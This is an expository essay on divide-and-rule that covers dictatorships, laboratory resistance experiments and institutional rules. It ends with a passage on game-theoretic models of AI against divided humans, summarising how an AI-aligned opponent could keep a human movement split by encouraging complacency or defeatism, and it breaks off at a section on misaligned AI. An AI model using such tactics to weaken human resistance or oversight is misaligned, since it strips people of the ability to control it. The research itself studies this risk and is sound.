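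According to Meng's *Accessing the State*, a central finding of research on dictatorships is that those with established institutions tend to last longest. This is only suggestive evidence that institutions help dictatorships survive, because secure dictators may find it easier to build institutions. About two thirds of authoritarian regimes since 1945 have had a ruling party, as Meng and colleagues report, and many of those parties collapsed when their founder died. Parties that existed before the regime took power usually have a base of their own, while those that a sitting president creates are typically his personal tools. So the fact that a regime has a party is little evidence that the party can restrain the ruler.

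Meng argues that institutions bind a leader only when they give other members of the elite access to the state. For example, a dictator who appoints someone else as defence minister hands over day-to-day control of the army. The minister can then defend his share of the spoils, but he can also stage a coup, which is the danger Roessler's rulers tried to escape by purging their allies. Meng and colleagues therefore think that sharing power could either lengthen or shorten a dictator's rule.

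## Do people in laboratory experiments resist divide-and-rule?

In Myerson's model, captains desert a ruler who cheats one of them because each expects the others to desert too. We can't easily learn from history whether real people would do the same, because we rarely know what they expected of one another and can't rerun events with one thing changed. Economists have therefore put students in the position of a ruler's targets, paid them according to how they did, and varied whether they could talk, whether they would meet again and what the ruler could see.

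### A leader and two responders

The political scientist Barry Weingast proposed the game in the 1990s as a model of how citizens restrain a state. The economists Timothy Cason and Vai-Lam Mui turned it into an experiment with a leader and two responders, here called Jonas and Karin.

If the leader leaves them alone, he gets 6 and they get 8 each. He can instead *transgress*, which means taking 6 from one or both of them. Half of what he takes is lost, so he gains 3 from each victim. If he robs only one, he passes 1 of his 3 units to the other, the beneficiary. Jonas and Karin then decide at the same time whether to challenge him, which costs each challenger 1. If both challenge, the robbery fails and the leader gets nothing. A lone challenge only lowers the challenger's own payoff by 1.

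| Leader's choice (payoffs: leader, Jonas, Karin) | Neither challenges | Only Jonas | Only Karin | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves both alone | 6, 8, 8 | 6, 7, 8 | 6, 8, 7 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Robs both | 12, 2, 2 | 12, 1, 2 | 12, 2, 1 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Robs Jonas, pays Karin | 8, 2, 9 | 8, 1, 9 | 8, 2, 8 | 0, 7, 7 |

If the leader robs both Jonas and Karin, they face a stag hunt. Each gains by challenging if the chance that the other will challenge is above 1/6, so the leader takes a considerable risk. Robbing only Jonas is safer. Karin gets 9 if she stays quiet, 8 if she challenges alone and 7 if they both challenge, so a selfish Karin never challenges. Jonas knows this, so he doesn't pay for a challenge that would fail. The leader can therefore take 6 from Jonas by paying Karin a bribe of 1.

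So if everyone is selfish and the game lasts one round, the leader always transgresses. Letting Jonas and Karin talk shouldn't help, because Karin would have no reason to keep a promise to challenge.

### What repetition does for each side

Weingast thought that repetition could solve the problem. Suppose the leader and the two responders play indefinitely and use *trigger strategies*. The leader leaves both responders alone as long as neither has ever let a transgression pass, and otherwise robs both in every later round. Each responder challenges every transgression as long as the other has always done so, and otherwise never challenges again.

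If the leader now robs Jonas, Karin can accept this and get 9 now and 2 in every later round, or challenge and get 7 now and 8 in every later round. Challenging gives her 2 less now but 6 more in each later round, so she does at least as well by challenging when 6δ/(1 − δ) is at least 2, that is, when the discount factor δ is at least 0.25. The leader expects them to resist and so never transgresses. The responders also have to agree on which acts count as transgressions, and Weingast thought constitutions could help them do so.

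But a leader can also act on what happened in earlier rounds. Cason and Mui consider one who robs Jonas as long as Karin cooperates, and switches to robbing Karin if she ever challenges him on Jonas's behalf. He gives up only if Jonas then challenges him on Karin's behalf. A selfish Karin will never resist this leader, because she already gets 9 a round and could get at most 8 by resisting.

Karin might resist if she resents the robbery, but she has to consider whether Jonas would do the same. Suppose, in a simpler version of their model, that each unit the leader keeps from a robbery bothers Karin as much as losing half a unit herself. Taking the bribe is then worth 9 − 4 = 5 to her, and defeating the leader is worth 7. In a single round, she would therefore join Jonas if she were sure that he would challenge.

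Now suppose that after each round there is a 7/8 chance of another, and the leader punishes disloyal beneficiaries. Taking the bribe every time is worth 40 to Karin in total. If she challenges and Jonas feels as she does, they defeat the leader twice and he then leaves them alone, which is worth about 62 to her. If Jonas is selfish, he takes the bribe as soon as he is offered it, and Karin is the victim from then on, which leaves her with a total of about −8. So even if she is certain that Jonas will challenge in this round, when he is the victim, she joins him only if she is at least 68% sure that he would do the same for her in the next.

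### Strangers who meet once

Cason and Mui (2007) tested a one-round game in *Communication and coordination in the laboratory collective resistance game*. The sessions they later reused as a baseline had 144 students from Purdue University in the United States and Monash University in Australia, half of whom could send messages. Each student played the game 50 times, with new partners drawn at random each time. The instructions didn't mention leaders, victims or robbery. "Person 1" chose an "earnings square", and the other two chose X or Y.

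Without messages, leaders left both responders alone only 7% of the time, close to the zero predicted if all players are selfish. When the responders could tell each other whether they intended to challenge, this rose to 25–37%, depending on whether they sent the messages before or after the leader's decision. The messages were not binding, so they should have made no difference if all players were selfish. Cason and Mui attribute the effect to beneficiaries who will give up money to stop the leader from taking from the other responder. Rigdon and Smith repeated the experiment in a 2010 working paper and also found that communication reduced transgression. Their new treatments gave further evidence that players cared about more than their own payoffs.

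In one version, the leaders could read the messages before deciding. The responders then wrote different things, and the leaders used the messages to choose whom to rob. A leader who sees that Jonas plans to resist and Karin doesn't should rob Jonas and pay Karin, because he needs only the beneficiary's loyalty.

### Three people who meet again

Cason and Mui's 2014 study of repetition involved another 378 students in 42 sessions. Some played all 50 rounds with the same two partners, and some changed partners every eight rounds. For a third set, the experimenter threw an eight-sided die after each round and changed the groups if it showed an 8, so groups also lasted eight rounds on average, but nobody knew which round would be the last. In half of the treatments, after seeing the leader's choice, each responder could send one private message to the other, saying which option he or she intended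 to pick.

The table shows what happened after the first 20 rounds. "Defeated" is the share of divide-and-rule robberies that both responders challenged.

| Partners | Leaders who transgressed, no messages | With messages | Robberies defeated, no messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New every round | 92.5% | 75.3% | 7.1% | 14.8% |
| Same for 8 rounds | 79.8% | 60.1% | 8.4% | 16.0% |
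| Same until the die showed 8 | 87.9% | 53.2% | 9.5% | 26.9% |
| Same for 50 rounds | 67.4% | 44.3% | 14.0% | 22.4% |

Repetition alone reduced transgression only a little. The reduction was clear when partners stayed together for 50 rounds, weak when they stayed together for eight, and statistically indistinguishable from zero when a die roll decided whether play continued. The die gave a discount factor of 0.875, far above the 0.25 that Weingast's trigger strategies require, yet leaders still robbed somebody almost nine times in ten. Messages reduced transgression under every arrangement, although the evidence is marginal for groups that stayed together for eight rounds.

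The known last round did less damage than a known last year in the tax game with the reward. The transgression game has several equilibria even when it lasts one round, so players can still threaten one another with a worse equilibrium near the end. Leaders transgressed most when a die determined the game's length, though the differences between the three kinds of repetition could be due to chance.

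The payoffs explain why so many leaders kept attempting robbery. A leader who robs one responder gets 8 if it works and 0 if it fails, but is certain to get 6 if he leaves both alone. In a single round, robbery therefore earns more on average if it fails less than 25% of the time. It failed less often than that in seven of the table's eight cells, and 26.9% of the time in the eighth.

The leaders also discovered divide-and-rule on their own. Almost half of all attempts to rob both responders came in the first ten rounds, and 69% of those attempts failed. After that, 95.5% of transgressions targeted one responder. The high failure rate is a little surprising, since people often coordinate badly in stag hunts when they can't talk (Blume, Kriss and Weber, 2016, *Pre-Play Communication with Forgone Costly Messages*). But some of these responders could talk, and each needed only 1/6 confidence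 that the other would resist.

### Hiding who resisted

Leaders punished disloyalty much as the theory predicts. In nine of the eight-round games where the leader transgressed in at least six rounds, only the beneficiary challenged in the first round, and the leader went on to rob the beneficiary in eight of them. In another thirteen of these games, both responders challenged in the first round, and the leader went on to rob the beneficiary in ten. Selecting games in which the robbery continued might exaggerate the pattern, but a statistical analysis of all the repeated treatments also found that leaders were more likely to switch victims after a beneficiary challenged. A challenge by the victim had no measurable effect on what leaders did next.

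Some leaders gave up instead. In 30 of the eight-round games, the leader robbed someone at least once but had stopped by the end, and in 26 of these a beneficiary had challenged him. A beneficiary who stood up for the victim could therefore end the robbery, but she risked becoming the next target.

To test how much the fear of becoming the next target mattered, Cason and Mui ran six more sessions without messages in which the computer shuffled the responders' labels every round. The same three players stayed together, and the leader could see that a beneficiary had challenged, but he couldn't tell in the next round which of the two it had been. Beneficiaries challenged 30.2% of the time, compared with 12.8% when the labels were fixed. The share of robberies defeated rose from 8.4% to 24.8%, about as high as in any of the sessions with private messages.

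This result also suggests that money was not the only reason beneficiaries stayed quiet in the earlier results, because hiding their identity changed their behavior even though the bribe was the same. At least some of them would have helped the victim if it had been safe.

Resistance also became rarer the longer a group stayed together. Cason and Mui expected this, since beneficiaries who dislike the robbery have the most to gain from showing it early. When a group's resistance succeeds, its leader stops robbing and the group drops out of the count, so the late robberies happen mostly in groups that have given up resisting. If everyone followed Weingast's trigger strategies, there would be no transgressions to resist.

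### Which messages worked

A beneficiary's message mattered more than a victim's. Adding up the figures for the four treatments with messages gives:

| Who said they would challenge | Divide-and-rule robberies | Defeated |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 461 | 0% |
| Only the victim | 1,107 | 2% |
| Only the beneficiary | 173 | 19% |
| Both | 571 | 59% |

A victim's promise to challenge had almost no effect unless the beneficiary promised too, because the victim needed to know whether the beneficiary would give up money to help. Beneficiaries promised to challenge in about a third of robberies. The two defeated 59% of robberies when both had promised, but only 19% when the beneficiary alone had. In nearly half of all robberies, the victim offered to challenge and the beneficiary declined, which saved most of these victims the cost of a hopeless challenge. Only one of the two challenged in 28% to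 42% of robberies without messages, and in 22% to 29% with them.

The messages also predicted responders' choices better than their past behaviour did. Cason and Mui think this is because a partner who challenged last round may have given up since, while a message refers to the current round. The leader never saw the messages, so a beneficiary could use them to show which side she was on without the risk of a challenge, which the leader would see.

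Even so, when both responders promised to challenge, 41% of robberies succeeded. A message could only be X or Y, which left plenty of room for doubt. In *Rich Communication, Social Motivations, and Coordinated Resistance against Divide-and-Conquer* (Cason and Mui 2015), responders could write whatever they liked. The share of robberies defeated rose from 15% with restricted messages to 58% with free text. The leader gets 6 for leaving both responders alone. Robbing one brings him 6.8 on average if 15% of robberies fail, but only about 3.4 if 58% fail.

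The study separated two possible reasons for the improvement. People in a conversation can write what they like, and they can exchange several messages before deciding. Writing freely accounted for more of the effect than having extra chances to signal. Siyu Wang and Daniel Houser have since investigated why natural language works better than a bare statement of intent, hypothesizing that it also conveys how strongly the sender wants the other person to go along. A victim who types "please, if he does it to me today he'll do it to you tomorrow" also gives the beneficiary a reason to help, which a choice between X and Y cannot do.

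If talk is this effective, rulers should want to stop it or listen in. Cason and Mui point to a Chinese rule, new when they wrote, that required official proof of identity before people could post on microblogs. They also point to disputes over whether employers may monitor what staff write about trade unions on the company network. They suggest that an autocrat has reason to fear even nonpolitical clubs and cafés, since people learn there which of their neighbours would stand by them.

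### Groups and buyers

The experiments described so far treat each side as one person, while Weingast had in mind large sections of society. In *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game*, Cason and Mui (2015) ran the repeated game with a small group in place of each individual player. Leaders transgressed and responders resisted at the same rates as in the individual game, even though other experiments have often found that groups behave more selfishly than individuals, which should make a beneficiary easier to buy off. Messages between the responders again helped.

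The other set of experiments uses the naked-exclusion game, where theory predicts that a seller who signs up buyers one after another can keep out a cheaper rival at little or no cost.

Jan Boone, Wieland Müller and Sigrid Suetens tested this prediction, and the published summary of their experiment supports only half of it. Sellers who made their offers in sequence kept the rival out more often than sellers who approached everyone at once, but without the cost advantage that the theory predicts. One possible reason is that the backward reasoning is hard for buyers. The first buyer signs for nothing only if she has worked out what the second and third would do if she refused. She may also dislike being exploited enough to refuse a stingy offer.

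Claudia Landeo and Kathryn Spier also tested naked exclusion in the laboratory. Neither experiment matched the same buyers with the same seller repeatedly, so they can't show whether a seller would punish a buyer who refused. Such punishment held back the beneficiaries in the transgression game.

### What students can tell us about states

The students at Purdue earned about US$25 to US$40 for a session of around 50 rounds, well under a dollar a round. A beneficiary who helped to defeat a robbery gave up 2 of her 9 units, or a few dimes at most. People who give up that much out of sympathy or anger might not do so if they stood to lose a government job or go to prison. The leader also couldn't raise the bribe. If he had passed on 2 units instead of 1, he would still have made 7, more than the 6 from honest behaviour, and Karin would have had to give up 3 to stop him. The kleptocrat who outbids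 a revolt, by contrast, offers the invited group everything he can get. The small stakes and the fixed bribe probably make resistance look easier in the laboratory than it is elsewhere.

Having only two responders makes resistance even easier. It succeeds only if both challenge, so neither can free ride. A citizen among a million faces Tullock's problem as well as Karin's. The experiments therefore measure whether people trust each other enough to act together, but not whether they would act if others could do it for them. The Hong Kong march provided a test of the second question, with discouraging results.

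Other features of the experiments favour the leader. The students were anonymous, had no shared history, and in most treatments could send each other at most one bit of information. Real opponents often share leaders, newspapers and friends. A successful challenge in the game costs the leader one round's income, and he can then try again. Citizens who could remove him permanently would have more to gain from acting together, but also more to fear from his attempts to stop them.

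These results are somewhat uncertain because people in the same session influence one another. Although there were 522 participants, most treatments had only six or eight independent observations. The researchers also used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to find an effect in the expected direction. Results varied widely between sessions. Among groups that stayed together for 50 rounds and could send messages, leaders transgressed 10% of the time in one session and 94% in another. Most of the evidence on this game comes from the same two researchers, although Rigdon and Smith confirmed one of the main findings. Psychologists have studied the game less, and Gordon (2025) observes that psychological research on how power affects decisions often overlooks what subordinates can do together.

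So we shouldn't expect the rates to carry over to a real country, but the comparisons between treatments are a better guide. Private messages reduced transgression whether or not the partners would meet again. Hiding the identity of challengers more than doubled the rate at which beneficiaries resisted, with the same bribe and the same kind of people. Higher stakes probably wouldn't reverse the effect of hiding identities, since a harsher punishment gives a beneficiary more reason to want her identity hidden.

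The closest real counterparts to the game are conflicts between one powerful party and a few organized groups that meet regularly. Cason and Mui mention American airlines, where management used the bankruptcy courts to impose concessions on particular unions. Some of the unions responded by forming Airline Workers United, which brought together workers from different occupations and companies. Each union was large enough to matter, knew it might be the next target and could talk to the others in private, so its members were in much the same position as Jonas and Karin when they can send each other messages.

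## Which rules make a group harder to divide?

Jonas and Karin couldn't change the rules of their game because the experimenters had set them, but committees, unions and countries often can change theirs. The ruler's tricks depend on conditions such as a spare vote or the freedom to make separate deals, and a rule can remove those conditions. Most such rules also have drawbacks for the group.

### Requiring more votes

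If all three neighbours had to agree to the sale, Dal Bó's developer couldn't get the green space for almost nothing. But unanimity also lets any member block a good proposal. Suppose the houses would earn the developer 400 and the sale would cost the neighbours 300 in total. Any payment between 300 and 400 could leave everyone better off, but if each neighbour holds out for 150, the total is 450 and the sale fails. In *Antibankruptcy*, Baird and Rasmussen (2010) compare a similar problem in large bankruptcies, where many investors own pieces of a company's debt, to buying a city block from the owners of its many small lots.

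A high threshold protects the group only if the ruler needs the votes. If he wants to prevent a decision, a unanimity rule lets him do it by bribing one member, just as Jimmy Hoffa needed only one juror to block a verdict. In the Polish parliament of the 17th and 18th centuries, one deputy could end the session and cancel everything it had passed, and foreign powers bribed deputies to do so.

Dal Bó considers a compromise in which the committee keeps majority rule but can switch to unanimity, by secret ballot, after hearing the developer's offers. If she offers only pivotal bribes, the neighbours all vote to switch, because each would then have to be fully compensated. To get her sale, she must pay enough of them to block the switch:

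| Votes needed to switch to unanimity | What the sale costs the developer |
|---|---|
| 3 | 100 |
| 2 | 200 |
| 1 | 300 |

If the switch needs all three votes, she can block it by compensating one neighbour in full to vote against it. The other two then vote for the sale in return for pennies. If any one neighbour can trigger the switch, she has to compensate all three, but each of them then has a veto, so the hold-out problem returns. Dal Bó sees a version of this compromise in the US Congress, where members can choose whether a bill must pass one committee or two.

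### Agreements that members can't break

A contract can protect the neighbours, though merely promising one another to vote no gains them nothing. Suppose they agree, before the developer makes any offers, that anyone who votes yes must pay 50 to each of the other two. Voting yes then costs each neighbour 100 whatever the others do, so the developer has to pay each of them 100. If all three vote yes, the fines cancel out, and the developer's 300 covers their losses from the sale. She will build only if the houses are worth more than 300 to her. Larger fines would let the neighbours take some of her profit.

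Dal Bó notes that such schemes work only if members can afford the fines and someone, like a disciplined party, can enforce them. The contract must also be hard to cancel. If two neighbours could cancel it, the developer could buy their votes to cancel it as cheaply as she would have bought their votes for the sale. A briber may also be able to buy a disciplined party's leaders for less than its members would cost.

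Labour law protects workers in a similar way. Without it, an employer could end a strike by offering a few workers a bonus to return. Under the US National Labor Relations Act of 1935, a union chosen by most of the workers in a unit negotiates for all of them, and the employer must bargain with it instead of making separate deals. Workers who would have negotiated better terms alone are worse off under this rule.

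The law also protects strikers, but not completely. *Coase's Paradox* (Harris, 2002) describes a strike at Mackay Radio in San Francisco, where the company brought in staff from its other offices and promised eleven of them that they could stay, which five did. When the strike ended, the company took back some strikers but refused five prominent union leaders. In 1938 the Supreme Court ruled that the company could not punish those five for their union activity, but that it could let replacements keep the strikers' jobs. So an employer can't single out the leaders, but every striker still has a reason to go back before someone else takes the job.

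### Should votes be secret?

Dal Bó's answer depends on whether members care more about the outcome or about how they are seen to vote. Suppose again that the sale would cost each neighbour 100, but each now represents a street whose residents will punish him for selling.

If votes are open, the residents punish only those who voted yes, and the developer can use pivotal bribes, so she may need to cover only the punishment. If votes are secret, the residents can't tell who voted yes, so they punish all three if the sale passes. The developer can base her bribes only on the result, and she must then compensate two residents for both the sale and the punishment.

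| Cost of the residents' punishment | Price with open votes | Price with secret votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | almost 0 | 200 |
| 10 | 30 | 220 |
| 100 | 300 | 400 |
| 250 | 700 | 700 |

Secrecy matters most in general elections, because voters represent only themselves and nobody punishes them for their choice. When the punishment costs more than 200, secrecy no longer raises the price, so Dal Bó prefers open votes, which let residents remove the members who sold their votes and keep the honest ones. But he recommends secrecy if the residents are badly informed, since they might punish the wrong people.

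He thinks central banks fit this pattern. When he wrote, votes were secret at the European Central Bank, whose members might favour their own countries, and public at the US Federal Reserve, where he saw no such problem. But some of the Federal Reserve's voters are presidents of regional banks, so the contrast is weaker than he suggests.

Open votes protect legislators less when the briber is a government, because it can reward their constituents. Voters who get a new road in return for their representative's vote have no reason to punish him.

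A secret ballot doesn't always keep votes secret. A 2023 post on the Global Anticorruption Blog notes that in a very small district, party workers can infer how people voted from the totals. If a candidate pays all 30 voters in a village and gets 18 votes, he knows that 12 of them took his money and didn't vote for him. Ascencio and Chang argue that vote buying can itself make people doubt the ballot's secrecy, and someone who thinks the buyer can check may vote as instructed.

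Secrecy also makes contracts among members harder to enforce. If the neighbours can't see who voted yes, they can't collect the fines.

### Plaintiffs who settle one by one

Rules on equal treatment matter most when each deal weakens the people who haven't made one. Suppose three people each have a claim of 20 against the same company. A trial would cost the plaintiffs 30 in total, however many of them sued, and would cost the company 10. If all three sued together, each would net 10.

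Che and Spier calculate what the company pays if it makes all its offers at once. It offers one plaintiff 10, which is the most she could get from a trial, so she accepts. The other two would get 5 each if they sued, so the second accepts 5. The third would lose 10 by suing alone, so she settles for nothing. The company pays 15 in total for claims jointly worth 30. If the same damages were spread over a very large number of people, it would pay about 9.

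The result depends on who makes the offers and in what order:

| Who makes the offers | First plaintiff | Second | Third | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company, to the three as one body | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Company, to all three at once | 10 | 5 | 0 | 15 |
| Company, to one after another | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plaintiffs, all at once | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plaintiffs, one after another | 20 | 50 | 0 | 70 |

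When the company approaches the plaintiffs one at a time, the first knows that if she refuses, it will settle with the other two and leave her with a claim that isn't worth bringing. When the plaintiffs all name their prices at once, the company can safely reject one, since nobody will sue alone, so they undercut each other until they are asking for nothing.

The last row comes from Rutkowski and Stremitzer's *Plaintiffs Exploiting Plaintiffs*. Once the first plaintiff has settled for 20, the company needs only one more settlement to avoid a trial that would cost it 50. The second plaintiff can therefore demand the whole 50, which leaves the third with nothing. The company pays as much as it would have lost at trial, and most of it goes to one plaintiff, so unequal settlements don't prove that the defendant exploited anyone.

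Che and Spier find that the plaintiffs can get the full 30 from the company if they commit to a single decision by unanimous vote, because whoever gets the smallest offer will veto anything below 10. Plaintiffs can also resist division by paying one another to refuse offers. In the first section's example, Ann and Ben had claims of 10 each and faced a trial costing 12. The company offered Ann slightly more than 4 and Ben almost nothing. Ben could have paid Ann 1 to refuse, leaving her with 5 and him with 3 after a trial.

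A ban on unequal offers works if the company makes its offers at the same time, but it can fail if they come one after another. Suppose the company must offer Ben whatever Ann has accepted, and it offers Ann nothing. If she refuses, the rule doesn't apply, so the company can settle with Ben for 4 and leave her with a worthless claim. Ann therefore settles for nothing, and so does Ben. To prevent this, the rule would also have to entitle Ann to any better offer the company later makes to Ben.

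Acting together can also lead to more trials. Suppose Ann's and Ben's claims each have a 95% chance of being worth 7 and a 5% chance of being worth 11, and the company can't tell which. A trial costs each side 12. By Che and Spier's formulas, the case goes to trial about 10% of the time if the two act as one, but only 0.25% of the time if the company can divide them. The company can ignore a plaintiff who would lose money by suing alone, so a divided pair goes to trial only if both claims are large. But dividing plaintiffs also lowers what the company expects to pay for accidents, which gives it less reason to prevent them.

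This result can reverse if the defendant doesn't have enough money to pay everyone. Spier (2002), in *Settlement with Multiple Plaintiffs*, finds that negotiations then fail if two plaintiffs bargain separately and their results at trial are closely enough linked. Bargaining together raises both private and social welfare.

### Lenders to a failing company

A company in trouble can set its bondholders against one another with a coercive exchange offer. Suppose its bonds are worth 50 each as long as everyone keeps them. The company offers to swap each one for a new bond worth 40 if the holder first votes to strip the old bonds of their legal protections. If the vote succeeds, any remaining old bonds will be worth 20. For the holders, this works like a stag hunt. Those who expect most of the others to accept will accept too, so they may all end up with 40.

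In the United States, the Trust Indenture Act of 1939 bars a majority of bondholders from reducing the payments owed to any bondholder who doesn't consent, though the majority can still remove other protections. This rule creates hold-outs. Suppose a company owes 100 to each of four lenders and is worth 200 if it stays in business, but only 120 if sold for parts. The lenders would gain if each reduced its claim to 50, but each would rather keep its own claim of 100 and let the other three reduce theirs. *Three Faces of Creditor-on-Creditor Aggression* argues that many of the New Deal's bondholder reforms were misguided, and that they were meant to help scattered creditors who couldn't organize, a different problem from today's disputes. Baird and Rasmussen describe the typical creditor in a large bankruptcy as a professional investor with her own agenda.

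Each of the four lenders also has a reason to seize the company's assets before the others do, because the first gets 100, the second gets 20 and the others get nothing. The company can exploit this by paying whichever lender threatens it most. But once it files for bankruptcy, the *automatic stay* bars all of them from collecting, so none can gain by moving first.

In *No Exit?*, Baird and Casey (2013) describe the drawback of such mandatory rules, which is that investors can't design their rights to ensure that somebody monitors the company. A lender who could seize a warehouse as soon as a payment was late, for instance, would have good reason to watch the company closely. But they argue that sophisticated investors can escape the rules by putting assets into separate legal entities.

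### Public offers and private conversations

Making offers public often helps the ruler. In the vote-buying model of Louis-Sidois and Musolff, members accept much smaller bribes when they can see what the others were offered. A ban on bribery can therefore raise the price of votes even if nobody is caught, because the buyer must then make her offers in secret. Publishing the payments after the vote would let constituents punish the members who took them, without helping the buyer during the vote.

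Private conversation helps targets who lack confidence in one another, and in the laboratory it helped even where selfish players should have ignored it. But people can misuse the ability to warn one another. Barron and Guo's *The Use and Misuse of Coordinated Punishments* models a principal, such as an employer, who deals with a series of workers. The workers tell one another if she cheats, which gives her a reason to be honest. A worker can also do no work and threaten to report that she cheated him unless she pays. Such threats can destroy cooperation entirely, but investigating whether the workers did their jobs can deter them.

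### A constitution as a shared signal

People who can talk freely may still disagree about what is worth resisting. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) treats the defence of rights as a coordination problem that citizens' differences make hard to solve. Suppose the farmers care most about their land, the miners care most about their newspaper, and the ruler closes the newspaper. In the tax game, a group refuses to pay only if it is more than 62.5% sure that the other will refuse too. If the same threshold applies here and the miners think there is a 50% chance that the farmers will act over a newspaper, the miners do nothing, even if the farmers were ready to join them.

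Suppose both groups have agreed on a constitution that protects land and newspapers, and each expects the other to treat any breach as a reason to resist. The miners' estimate might rise to 90%, and they would then act. The constitution has changed what each group expects of the other without changing anyone's payoffs. Resisting a breach has become what economists call a *focal point*, an option that people choose because they expect others to choose it. If the ruler expects both groups to resist, he gains by leaving the newspaper alone. Weingast calls such limits self-enforcing.

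Focal points can also support rulers. In Myerson's model, they are the source of a ruler's power, the barriers that keep new leaders out, and the limits on the ruler.

A ruler's allies can also dispute whether he has broken the rules. Suppose some of the farmers' leaders say an emergency clause lets him close the newspaper. Even if most farmers aren't convinced, the claim helps him if it makes the miners doubt that the farmers see a breach, so that the miners' estimate falls below 62.5% again. A court that both groups trust could settle the question, which gives the ruler a reason to appoint his own judges.

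Agreement about the rules isn't enough if the ruler pays the farmers to stay out of it. Karin knew that the leader had robbed Jonas, but she earned more by staying quiet. In that case, the constitution helps only if the farmers expect to need the miners later. Mittal and Weingast, in *Constitutional Stability and the Deferential Court*, cite research finding that most new constitutions don't last and that the median democracy survives only sixteen years.

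### When dividing people serves the public

Competition authorities use divide-and-rule against cartels, groups of firms that secretly agree to keep prices high. Suppose two firms would each be fined 100 if convicted, and the authority has a 10% chance of convicting them if neither confesses. Each firm then faces an expected fine of 10 if both stay silent and a fine of 100 if it confesses, so neither confesses.

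A *leniency programme* cancels the fine of the first firm to confess. A firm that confesses alone now pays nothing, and its partner pays 100. If both confess, each has an even chance of being first and loses 50 on average. Each firm does better by confessing whatever the other does, since it loses 0 instead of 10 if the other stays silent and 50 instead of 100 if the other confesses. The firms therefore face a prisoners' dilemma. Since 1993, the United States has promised automatic immunity to the first firm to come forward, provided that no investigation has begun.

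If the authority had to treat both firms equally, it could get them to confess only by cutting every confessor's fine below 10. So a ban on discriminatory offers would protect cartels as well as plaintiffs. Enforceable agreements and private channels would also help cartels, and the law deals with this by treating coalitions differently according to their purpose. Courts won't enforce a contract to fix prices, but American law has exempted trade unions from its ban on such combinations since 1914. Secret votes are less useful to a cartel, because its members need to see who is cheating.

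James Madison, who helped draft the US constitution, wanted to divide the citizens themselves. In 1787 he told Thomas Jefferson that *divide et impera*, "the reprobated axiom of tyranny", was with some qualifications the only policy by which a republic could be justly governed. He worried that a majority might oppress a minority. In a small country, the farmers might outnumber everyone else and vote to tax only the miners. A large country also has merchants, sailors and weavers, so a majority is less likely to share a motive for oppression. If it does, its members will find it harder to discover this and act together.

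Madison's remedy, a large republic, hinders any large coalition, including one with a just cause. If the government became oppressive, citizens would also find it harder to learn how many others wanted to remove it.

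## What have game-theoretic models of AI against divided humans found?

Since 2023 a few researchers have built game-theoretic models with artificial intelligence (AI) on one side and people on the other. Most treat humanity as a single player, so the AI has no coalition to divide. There are two main exceptions. Park and Tegmark (2023), in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, model a protest movement whose parts fight the AI industry separately. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, models what humans can get by bargaining with an AI, including when human groups compete to supply it.

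### A war fought part by part

Park and Tegmark want to explain why people whose livelihoods AI threatens don't act together. Illustrators are already losing work, while lawyers, who may be next, have done little to help them. In their model, the opponent is a movement of AI companies and their backers.

The people's movement has *m* parts and its opponent has *n*, lined up on either side of a front. Each battle sets one part against one part, and the winner pushes the front forward by one part. A side loses the war when the front has passed all its parts. Let *s* be the opponent's total strength relative to the movement's. Each opposing part is then *x* = *sm*/*n* times as strong as each part of the movement, which wins a battle with probability 1/(1 + *x*). Its chance of winning the war is

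*q* = (1 − *x*ᵐ)/(1 − *x*ᵐ⁺ⁿ)

or *m*/(*m* + *n*) if *x* is exactly 1.

Suppose a united movement faces an opponent that has ten parts and is four times as strong overall. Each part has 0.4 of the movement's strength, so the movement wins 71% of its battles and has a 60% chance of winning the war. If the movement splits in two, each half has 0.5 of its original strength. The movement then wins only 56% of its battles, and its chance of winning the war falls to 39%.

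| Opponent's relative strength | Movement in one part | Two parts | Three parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 96% | 97% |
| 2 | 80% | 84% | 79% |
| 4 | 60% | 39% | 8% |
| 8 | 22% | 0.6% | under 0.1% |

Park and Tegmark prove that complete unity is best against a strong enough opponent. Division can help against a weak one, because a united movement that loses its first battle has no other part left to keep fighting. With ten opposing parts, unity becomes the best choice once the opponent is about 2.5 times as strong.

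The movement also benefits from its opponent's divisions. Against a *united* opponent four times as strong, a united movement would win only 20% of the time instead of 60%.

### Why members refuse to unite

In the second half of the model, the members vote on whether to merge into fewer parts, and any member can veto the merger. Merging costs each member *c*, and victory gives each member a benefit *b* in every later period. A member agrees if the total value of victory, multiplied by the increase in the chance of winning, is at least *c*.

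Suppose the opponent is four times as strong, so merging two parts raises the chance of winning from 39% to 60%. Merging costs each member 10, and victory is worth 6 a year. With a discount factor of 0.9, victory is worth 54 in total, and each member gains about 11.5 from merging. Small changes in what a member believes or cares about reverse the decision:

| Member | Expected gain from merging | Vote |
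|---|---|---|
| Judges everything correctly | 11.5 | merge |
| Has a discount factor of 0.8 | 5.1 | veto |
| Thinks victory is worth 3 a year | 5.8 | veto |
| Thinks the opponent is twice as strong | −2.2 | veto |
| Thinks the opponent is ten times as strong | 4.9 | veto |

Park and Tegmark call the last four members myopic, naive, complacent and defeatist. They add the "collaborationist", who expects to gain if the AI companies win and would veto a merger even if it were free. In this example, members gain most from merging if they think the opponent is five or six times as strong. So an opponent can keep them apart by persuading them that the danger is small or that resistance is hopeless.

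The model probably understates how hard it is to unite. Members pay for a merger only if everyone agrees to it, so nobody can free-ride and nobody risks acting alone. Those are the main obstacles in Tullock's account of revolution and in the stag hunt, respectively.

The opponent also never makes a decision, such as bribing one part of the movement, threatening another or making an offer. The model therefore shows how division harms a movement but not how a ruler could cause it.

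The historical examples illustrate divide and rule but don't show how often it fails, since Park and Tegmark chose cases in which it worked. Napoleon's 38,000 men beat 52,000 Piedmontese and Austrian troops in Italy by dividing them. Packaging companies founded the anti-littering group Keep America Beautiful, whose advertisements shifted the blame for waste to individuals and, according to Park and Tegmark, split the environmental movement. Park and Tegmark also collect statements by AI executives that would encourage complacency or defeatism, but say that these don't prove any intent to divide.

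### What humans can withhold from an AI

Mohseni examines the hope that humans and AI will keep needing each other, so that both continue to gain from cooperation even if the AI is *misaligned*, meaning it pursues goals its developers and users did not intend.

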